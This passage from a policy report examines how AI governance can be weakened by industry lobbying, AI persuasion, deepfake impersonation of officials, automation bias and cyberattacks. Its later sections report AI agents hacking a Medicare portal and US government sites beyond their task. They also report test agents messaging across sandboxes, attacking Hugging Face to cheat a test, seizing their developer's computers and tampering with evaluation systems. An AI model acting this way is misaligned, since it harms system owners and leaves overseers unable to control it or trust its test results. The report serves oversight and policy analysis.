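This case is therefore better evidence for the Delphi expert's view that political change makes governing bodies vulnerable than for the theory that companies capture them. The center still tests models, but an institute whose purpose changes after an election is a less dependable source of warnings, regardless of who wanted the change.

### The accord of September 2026

In 2026, the US government has used its power over AI developers inconsistently, and mostly not to set binding safety rules. The Justice Department has orders to challenge state AI laws, while federal export controls delayed foreign access to an Anthropic model. Infobae reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, has formally demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy.

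On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves. The accord's main elements are internal controls, oversight by company boards and outside audits. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

These promises resemble what several bills would require. If they were law, a regulator could investigate a company that broke one and a court could fine it, but under the accord the other signatories and the public can only complain. The audits could still give officials information they now lack, if the auditors report to someone outside the company.

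The accord came at the end of a quarter in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying, and OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight, among other topics. The timing suggests that the lobbying may have led to the accord, but it isn't proof, because OpenAI's agents had hacked another company in July. The hack gave the government a reason to want commitments and OpenAI a reason to lobby.

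OpenAI also asked for protection from antitrust law so that competitors could share information. This protection might ease the pressure to race, since companies could warn each other about dangers and agree on precautions, but it might also help them agree on what to tell regulators. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments so often defer to it. Letting officials attend the companies' meetings would preserve much of the safety benefit and reduce the risk that companies coordinate their lobbying.

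### Can industry influence improve regulation?

Regulators need information that only companies have, so cutting off contact between the two would make regulation worse. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI. For example, outside evaluators could not have read the transcripts of the July attack without OpenAI's cooperation.

Companies can give regulators useful facts and self-serving arguments in the same testimony. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who had fought cybercrime. They gave Congress real expertise, mixed with points that suited their employer. A committee with its own specialists can separate the two and may learn from such testimony, but the same testimony may mislead a committee without them.

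Not all AI companies want weak rules. Anthropic endorsed Wiener's California law in 2025, before the governor signed it. In 2026, it gave $40 million to Public First Action, part of the network that helped elect Wiener. It has also asked Congress for federal rules. Anthropic would be working against capture if capture only meant less regulation for AI companies.

*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some lawmakers suspect a different motive and see the campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors. This is Stigler's original theory, and it is plausible when a company already does what a new law would require, because the law then costs its competitors more. It is less convincing for rules that apply only to the largest models, because a start-up that can't afford to train such a model has nothing to comply with. One economist told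 Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Such rules are most likely to hurt large developers that have spent less on safety, and making them spend more may be what the public needs.

Accusing regulators of capture can help a company avoid rules. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate warnings about capture are sincere. They cite research on Boston, where the idea that regulators were captured helped justify deregulating taxi and ride-hailing services. They also think it is too early to call American AI policy captured while the debate is still going on.

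*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator partly because powerful AI companies, and other industries that AI threatens, would compete to control it. This is a fair warning, but private regulators have the same problem. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which supports a system of competing private regulators, acknowledges that these regulators might help AI companies cheat in order to win their business. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to design any regulator carefully, whether public or private, rather than a good reason to have none.

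Anyone who discounts Anthropic's support for regulation because Anthropic might profit should discount the opposition of OpenAI's president and investors for the same reason.

### Which bodies are within reach, and what protects them

Legislatures are the most exposed to company influence, at least in the United States. Most of the documented lobbying and all the spending on congressional races target them, and their members need to win elections. Safety institutes without a legal basis, including the American and British ones, are the easiest to redirect, though Britain's has kept its testing role.

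Standards bodies and outside evaluators attract less money but have fewer defences. Large companies can fill standards committees with their own engineers, and an expert at an EU think tank suspected that some were deliberately slowing the work down. Evaluators depend on developers for access and often for fees. Wei and colleagues' interviewees also said that auditors and company staff attend the same events, where auditors may pick up the industry's views without noticing.

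The EU AI Office's powers come from legislation, so a minister can't rewrite its mission, but companies can lobby the people above it. In 2023, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. EU legislators later postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Regulators in small markets face a more direct threat, because a company can withhold its product. Little of this research covers courts, perhaps because few people have studied them.

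Nobody has yet tested which safeguards work for AI regulators. Wei and colleagues call their own proposals preliminary:

- more technical expertise in government
- research money that doesn't come from industry
- stricter conflict-of-interest checks on officials who change jobs
- earlier access to policymaking for outside groups
- disclosure of lobbying

Disclosure makes influence visible and is the source of the lobbying figures, but most of the interviewees doubted that it was enough. It can also be incomplete. The super PAC Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

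The evidence that expertise helps comes mainly from other fields, such as the FDA's record with medical devices. There is also some evidence that public pressure works. Birhane and colleagues cite a review of climate activism that found strong evidence of an effect on public opinion and media coverage, and moderate evidence of an effect on voting. The public could put similar pressure on AI, since two thirds of voters in the November exit poll cited by NDTV Profit expected it to do society more harm than good. But such pressure works best on issues the public follows, such as elections and data centres, rather than on technical standards for testing models.

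The contrast between the AI Office and the American institute suggests that a legal basis protects a body's mission from a single minister, though two cases can't prove much. A steady income could protect its budget. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a tax on the AI sector to pay for oversight, so that funding would continue even if support in parliament fell. No results exist yet. If the regulator received a share of the industry's revenue, it would have a financial reason to want AI companies to grow, which a fixed sum would avoid.

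## How easily can officials be persuaded, impersonated or misled by AI?

A law can protect a regulator's mission and budget, but the regulator's officials can still be misled. Several experts in the Delphi study thought ministers were no harder to fool than anyone else. The evidence for this is patchy, because the largest experiments on AI persuasion tested members of the public, and much of what is known about impersonation comes from police warnings and criminal cases. Studies that tested officials directly on AI-written letters and AI advice found milder effects than the experts' comments suggest.

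### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

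The 56 debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers, who were also human persuaders, worked for a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | How far they shifted opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
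|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI shifted opinion by about 13 points. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back to practise against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

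AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. A debater's message averaged 54 words and 95 seconds of writing time, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Groups that made more claims, whether human or AI, shifted opinion further. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect a lie.

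In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more. This makes it less likely that participants in the earlier experiments were only being polite. But a regulator deciding whether to drop an investigation has much more at stake than someone giving away part of a £1 bonus.

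### Would it work on a minister?

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited online survey participants, so applying their results to officials takes some guesswork. AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). A specialist at an AI regulator may know far more than either group, and could be harder to persuade than the participants were.

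Already having an opinion did little to protect participants from persuasion. Of those who opposed a proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. But unlike a minister who reverses a position, they didn't have to explain the change to their party, the press or the public.

The slowness of government protects officials better. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. If a regulation is signed ten months after the first meeting, most of the effect of one conversation at that meeting will have worn off. It won't have had time to wear off for a legislator who votes on a late amendment the same afternoon. Someone with an AI could also talk to the same official every week,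 and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

Advisers who weren't part of the conversation can also help by checking the claims made in it. At five minutes per claim, checking 37 claims takes about three hours. One adviser can do this for an important submission, but 50 submissions would take about a month of full-time work. A page limit on submissions would remove some of AI's advantage, but AI could still be persuasive, since the restricted version still matched the best debaters. Labels may not help much. In earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, telling people that AI had written a message didn't make it less persuasive.

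Officials are more likely to ask a chatbot for background on a proposal, and to trust it because it isn't obviously lobbying for anyone, than to spend 14 minutes chatting with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a developer could influence debates by deciding which positions its models will argue for, though they didn't observe this.

A test on real officials would be feasible. Researchers writing in Good Authority used email to recruit 232 elected local officials in the United States, including mayors, county commissioners and school board members, for an online experiment on how policymakers respond to policy evidence. A similar experiment that replaced the evidence with an AI conversation would show how much of the effect remains among professional decision-makers.

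### Borrowed faces and voices

Impersonating an official may be easier than persuading one. In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. According to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them.

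These targets were senior officials, so the case is more relevant to governing bodies than an experiment on the public. But a list of people contacted shows only that a stranger could reach them, not that they were deceived.

The Rubio case was part of a longer pattern. The FBI first dated a campaign of such impersonations to April 2025, then found evidence going back to 2023, according to CyberScoop's *FBI says ‘ongoing’ deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials dates back to 2023*. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) quotes the bureau's alert, which describes AI-generated voice and text messages in the names of cabinet members, White House officials and members of Congress. The impostors ask about US policy, offer meetings with important people, and request personal documents or money. Their targets include officials' relatives and friends. A ministry can train its staff and screen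 its email, but it has little control over how relatives and friends respond to these messages.

In May 2026, police in Singapore confirmed a more elaborate case, in which scammers faked an entire video meeting. The Straits Times' *Victim loses at least $4.9m in scam involving deepfakes of PM Wong* reports that a man received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the country's Cabinet Secretary. An email asked for urgent funding because of the situation in the Strait of Hormuz and included a letter of guarantee bearing the prime minister's signature. The man signed a non-disclosure agreement and joined a Zoom call.

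The call appeared to be a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and other officials. The police later obtained footage of such a call. According to CNA's *Police obtain footage of fake Zoom meeting in scam impersonating PM Wong*, the footage also showed Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and a representative of the investment company BlackRock, and the fake prime minister thanked the victim for attending. The man transferred at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million). He discovered the fraud only when he felt uneasy and contacted the real Cabinet Secretary.

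The police noticed that the speakers' lips didn't match the sound and that all the speech came from one account. These clues are useful afterwards, but someone who believes he is talking to the prime minister may not be watching the speaker's lips, and better software will probably remove the clues.

The scam in Singapore harmed the government by making real invitations from the Cabinet Secretary look suspicious, even though the officials lost no money and the scammers didn't need to deceive any of them. Impersonation can also deprive an agency of information. The FBI has warned about AI-generated videos in which one of its leaders seems to tell people to report crimes on a fake FBI website. Complaints filed there go to criminals, and the FBI may never hear about the crimes. If someone copied the AI Office's whistleblower tool, a developer's employee could unknowingly send evidence to the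 wrong people and lose their job.

People who advise governments on AI are also targets. Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026) describes a campaign that the cybersecurity company Proofpoint discovered. The hackers posed as a former US official, proposed working together on AI, and then sent their targets to websites that steal passwords. They approached fewer than ten people at a handful of organizations. This kind of trick doesn't require AI, but with AI hackers could also imitate a familiar voice or face and keep up many such conversations at once.

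### 32,000 letters to legislators

Sending officials thousands of messages from people who don't exist is another form of impersonation. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested this by sending about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 US state legislators. According to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*, students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote the rest. The emails argued for left-wing or right-wing positions on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes.

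Legislators replied to 17.3% of the letters written by people and 15.4% of those written by AI, according to Causes. In their own account for Brookings, Kreps and Kriner report that reply rates did not differ on three of the six issues. They conclude that legislators may be susceptible to misuse of AI models.

About 16,000 letters of each kind were sent, and the AI letters got roughly 300 fewer replies than the students' letters. Chance would not normally produce a gap that large, so some offices must have seen a difference between the letters and found the AI ones a little less worth answering. But the gap offers little defence, because someone using AI could have got as many replies as the students did by sending about 12% more letters.

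A reply is also weak evidence of influence. Many offices routinely answer constituents, often without the legislator reading the letter, and a polite reply doesn't mean the legislator will vote differently. The experiment shows that AI letters got through to the people who handle the mail, but not whether the letters changed legislators' idea of what voters wanted.

AI has become much better at correspondence since 2020. GPT-3 learned from the students' letters and wrote single emails, whereas today's models can also answer follow-up questions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. An office that writes back to check whether a constituent exists may therefore get a convincing answer from an AI. The small gap in reply rates has probably narrowed too, though only a new experiment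 could confirm this.

The volume of AI-written comments may matter more to a regulator than their quality. Suppose the imagined agency usually gets 300 comments on a proposed rule, and an officer spends ten minutes on each, or 50 hours in total. If someone uses AI to send 20,000, reading them all would take more than 3,300 hours, a year's work for two of its twelve case officers. The agency could ignore comments from people who haven't proved their identity, but some real citizens would then give up on commenting. It could count the comments for and against the rule, which is what the sender wants. It would most likely ask an AI tool to summarize them.

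### When officials take a machine's advice

Overreliance, also called automation bias, can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, according to the research summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026).

Experiments in a public sector setting have found less bias toward following algorithms than one might expect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and the source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

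In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a realistic but fake system for predicting crime, Dutch police officers also trusted the system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and didn't follow it blindly. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

These officers would catch some of a machine's errors, mainly the ones that surprised them. Suppose the imagined regulator's tool makes 24 serious mistakes a year, of which 12 are false alarms and 12 are missed disclosures. Most filings are fine, so the officers expect a clean summary. They question the false alarms and correct 10 of them, but the 12 summaries with missed disclosures look normal and all get through. Of the 14 mistakes that remain, 12 favour the companies, so the review has made the tool's errors more one-sided even though the officers didn't defer to it.

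Some people trust AI too little. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people making decisions strongly prefer human advice. Policymakers seem to share this preference. In the experiment registered as *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, which ran from July to October 2025, they chose between research summaries by experts, by AI, and by AI with expert supervision. They liked the supervised summaries best and strongly disliked the fully automated ones, even when the choices took account of savings in money and time. However, people under pressure don't always act on the preferences they state in a survey, and an official with 20,000 comments to read may settle for an automated summary.

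Language models may be harder to resist than a crime map because they can produce arguments. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a language model's answers, and then moved their own closer to the model's. They moved less when the model was wrong, so they weren't following it blindly, but their answers were no more accurate overall. The model was from the GPT-3.5 family, which is now very old. A newer one would be right more often, which should improve people's answers but would also give them fewer chances to learn when to doubt it.

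There is a little evidence from people who do this kind of work. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which a chatbot, when accurate, helped social services caseworkers answer factual questions. This is encouraging for agencies that test their tools first, but less so for an agency that buys a tool because its staff have no time to read.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but its strength seems to depend on the task, the tool's design and how accountable the user is, which may explain the mixed results. An officer who has to defend a decision in court has more reason to check the AI's output than one whose summary goes into a database. The experiments may also make officials look more careful than they are, because people probably pay more attention when they know researchers are watching than when they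 are working through dozens of filings in a normal week.

### Invented sources in official papers

AI errors can reach a government through a supplier, as they did in a 2025 report that Deloitte's Australian firm wrote for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report examined the rules and the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. According to Information Age, it cited academic reports that didn't exist, included a fake reference to a court decision, and misquoted a judge, whose name it also misspelled.

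The department published the report on its website. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media, and that Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about US$290,000 (BusinessNow gives the fee as A$439,000). The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a set of tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to BusinessNow, the original had left this out.

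Deloitte's staff trusted the tool too much, and the department in turn trusted Deloitte too much, apparently without looking up the references. The policymakers in the 2025 survey would probably have approved of this arrangement on paper, since it combined AI with expert supervision. The department didn't know AI had been used, so it had no reason to look for AI errors in particular.

Checking that the sources existed would have been cheap. For a report with 150 references, at five minutes each, the job would take 12.5 hours. At A$100 an hour, that would cost A$1,250, or roughly 0.3% of what Deloitte charged. Someone would also have to read the cited papers to find any that contradict the report's claims, and neither check would reveal evidence that the report left out.

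Lawyers who used chatbots have also put invented cases into court filings. Courts have some protection because the opposing side has good reason to look up a suspicious citation. That protection is weaker when only one side has a lawyer, or when the error comes from the judge's own office. A ministry has no opponent reading its reports before publication, which is one reason an outside academic was the one to find Deloitte's mistakes.

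### Which safeguards have been tested?

The evidence on impersonation consists of individual cases. ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones* describes how an executive at the carmaker Ferrari stopped a caller with a cloned voice by asking a personal question. In Singapore, the victim exposed the fraud by contacting the real Cabinet Secretary, but only after he had paid. An agency could require staff to call the person supposedly making a request, on a number it already has, before they pay any money or release files. This rule doesn't depend on anyone spotting a fake, so it should still work as fakes improve, but junior employees need to feel comfortable hanging up on someone who sounds like the minister.

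Singapore's police also publish a list of things officials never do by phone, email or video call, such as asking for a money transfer or bank login details. This helps people outside government, who have no number to call back to check a request. An AI regulator could similarly tell companies how it will and won't request confidential files.

Researchers have tested more safeguards against overreliance, mostly outside government. Making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation works, according to the summary in *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations are less dependable. They can make people rely on AI even more, and they help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. The police experiment fits this pattern, since officers couldn't use an explanation to check whether a crime was going to happen. *Confirmation bias* fits it too. People who saw arguments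 did better on questions the model had got wrong, perhaps because they could spot a bad argument.

A language model can also give people a second opinion on an AI's recommendation. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people had an AI model's recommendation to help them predict someone's income or whether an offender would reoffend. They made more accurate decisions and relied on the recommendation more appropriately when an algorithm also chose which parts of a language model's analysis to show them. The benefit came from choosing the analyses carefully, so just adding a second chatbot may not have the same effect.

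A person's second opinion is independent only if they haven't seen the first answer. At the imagined regulator, an officer could read 20 of the 200 pages in each filing, those on safety tests, and write down a judgement before opening the tool's summary. This would take 800 hours for 1,200 filings, or half an officer's year. If half of the twelve disclosures that the tool misses are in those pages, the officers could catch about six. Checking every second summary against the full filing would catch as many but take five times as long. The officers would have to vary the pages they read from one filing to the next, or companies would soon learn to put bad news in the pages that officers skip.

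## How exposed are government and developer computer systems to attacks by or with AI?

An intruder who can get into an agency's computers doesn't need to fool its officials. Spies now use AI to break into more systems with fewer people. AI agents have also broken into systems while doing ordinary research or taking a test, though nobody had planned an attack. The two threats need partly different defences, because a government can prosecute a criminal or expel a spy, but threats of punishment don't deter an AI agent that breaks into a system while looking for health statistics. The company running the agent may not even notice the break-in.

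### An espionage campaign with about 30 targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that its programming tool, Claude Code, was being used for espionage by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and considers this the first documented case in which an AI agent got into major companies and government agencies to collect intelligence.

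The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one phase, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of AI work, one person could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once. This could expose small public bodies, which may have been safe mainly because no skilled hacker had time for them.

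The AI's mistakes also hindered the group. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. If "a handful" means five, the group broke into about one target in six.

Anthropic is describing misuse of its own product and doesn't name the victims, so outsiders can't easily check its account. The company also sees only what people do with Claude. But this isn't the only case. An index entry for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 lists 37 labelled groups, although the labels don't show how many of them broke into anything.

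Anthropic noticed the campaign, investigated it for ten days and notified affected organizations. A government agency may therefore depend on an AI company to learn that it has been hacked. If the hackers ran the model on their own computers, no company could watch them and warn the agency.

### What the British tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far AI models can get in a cyberattack without human help. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Two years earlier, the best models could hardly do beginners' tasks.

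AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this second simulation as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

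AISI also tests models on shorter hacking tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete at that success rate was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year.

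Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump, partly because its tests are now too easy. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Experts timed just over a third of the tasks, and the other lengths are estimates. The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

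The simulated networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access a real attacker would first have to get. A real network may have alarms and people who respond to them. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ended the attack, only 0.95³², or 19%, of attacks would avoid every alarm, and a success rate of 6 in 10 would fall to about 1 in 9. With a 1% chance per step, 72% would avoid every alarm, and the success rate would still be more than 4 in 10. The danger to a real agency therefore depends heavily on how good its alarms are. AISI hasn't tested this, but it plans to add active defences to its simulations.

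### A break-in that took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine hacked an Australian government website when it couldn't get some of the data it was looking for. The site was an old portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The break-in didn't set off any alarm, and Services Australia, which runs the portal, didn't notice it.

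The OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian Medicare web portal copied unpublished statistics and internal files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence the agent had seen patient records, and that deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the break-in unacceptable and complained about how long OpenAI took to report it.

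Documents released to the Australian parliament show where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, in Australian time:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June: the agent breaks into the portal | 12 August: OpenAI has recorded the break-in | 54 |
| 12 August | 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 10 September | About 19 September: the prime minister's office learns of it | 9 |

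OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay after it discovered the break-in. It sent its email at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by then, though this doesn't prove that Altman knew about it.

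Australia's AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity coordinator also had to wait the full nine days. For three months, the institute didn't know about an event of the kind it exists to study, though it lost no files or money.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests. Kwon said this helped the company notify the state of New South Wales of another unauthorized access within 48 hours.

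In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans to create an AI safety regulator, and officials will look at making it a crime to fail to prevent such behaviour. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no existing law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, so the reporting rules are less settled than some headlines suggest. The government has published the recommendations but not the review's findings.

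A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the break-in within 48 hours of recording it, Services Australia would have had the email by 14 August, 27 days sooner. The first 54 days would have been the same, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the break-in. Shortening that period requires companies to monitor their agents or agencies to monitor their websites.

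The law would also have to define what companies must report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses near misses, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. If companies had to report only incidents that caused serious harm, the law might not cover the Medicare case. If they had to report every odd action by an agent, a small office could receive more reports than it could handle. Requiring them to report unauthorized access, whether or not it harmed anyone, would cover the Medicare case without requiring a report on every strange search.

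### American agencies and other companies' agents

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes two cases. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that programmers use to request government data, but collected only public information. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

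In a third case, involving the Census Bureau, agents used publicly available login details and again obtained only public information, according to *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти*. OpenAI has also notified dozens of other website owners about suspicious activity by its agents.

These incidents seem less serious than the Medicare break-in. The financial regulator said nobody had accessed non-public information, and the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. But Services Australia also had no evidence of an intrusion until OpenAI emailed it, so an agency's failure to find evidence is only weakly reassuring unless it keeps good records of who did what on its systems. Transluce, which evaluates AI, believes agents that appeared to be OpenAI's also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI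 hasn't confirmed this.

Other developers have had similar trouble. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that several other AI companies have disclosed that their models misbehaved, including by hacking websites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that his company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This is useful evidence about Australia, but it comes from Anthropic's search of its own records.

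### Agents that hacked another company and then their owner

The most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off many of the safeguards that its public products have. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages even though OpenAI had placed them in separate test environments. About 700 of them joined the attack to try to cheat on the test.

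OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details for its internal messaging system.

OpenAI at first thought it might be one of the victims. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI realized on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents and announced this a day later.

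By then, the agents had also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July, they gained full control of a group of research computers. In a separate incident the same day, they stole OpenAI login details and tampered with its cloud systems, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). Their targets included automated systems that evaluate models' performance. OpenAI says the records those systems reviewed were unaffected and that customers lost no data.

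Attacks on evaluation systems are a particular problem for a company that also sets its own safety rules, because a model that can alter its own test results could keep the company from adding the safeguards it has promised. There is no evidence that this happened in July, but evaluation systems need protection from the models they test as well as from outsiders.

OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, about six weeks earlier, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI admits it should have reacted sooner.

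OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system with knowledge of this incident, so the system may do worse on the next one. In another check after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to break into systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The agent in the Medicare case also ran without the safeguards used in public versions. An outside evaluator who sees only the public version of a model would therefore miss much of the danger inside the company.

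The evidence is better for the attack on Hugging Face than for the attack on OpenAI. METR's review covered events up to 13 July, so it left out OpenAI's loss of control over its research computers on 19 July. The public account of that loss comes from OpenAI itself, which checked it with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

### Why stolen model weights are hard to recover from

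Unlike most public bodies, developers also have model weights that attackers can steal. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model. A thief with enough computing power can run the model without the company's permission and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

A developer can't cancel a stolen copy of its model the way it can cancel a stolen password. It also can't ban the thief's account or look for signs of misuse, the way Anthropic did during the espionage campaign. Theft weakens a regulator's powers too. The EU's AI Office could order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but even if the developer obeyed the same day, the stolen copy would keep running.

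The weights of a large model make up a very big file, which gives the defender some time. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up one byte of storage, so the file is one terabyte. How long it takes to copy depends on the speed of the connection leaving the building:

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2 hours |
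| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | About 9 days |

OpenAI's agents attacked its internal networks from 13 to 19 July before an alert led the company to discover them. Six days would be more than enough to copy out the weights at the two higher speeds, but not at the lowest. Limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights is therefore a sensible precaution, although it would not stop an employee from carrying them out on a disk. The limit has to cover every network route out, and someone has to watch for unusual traffic.

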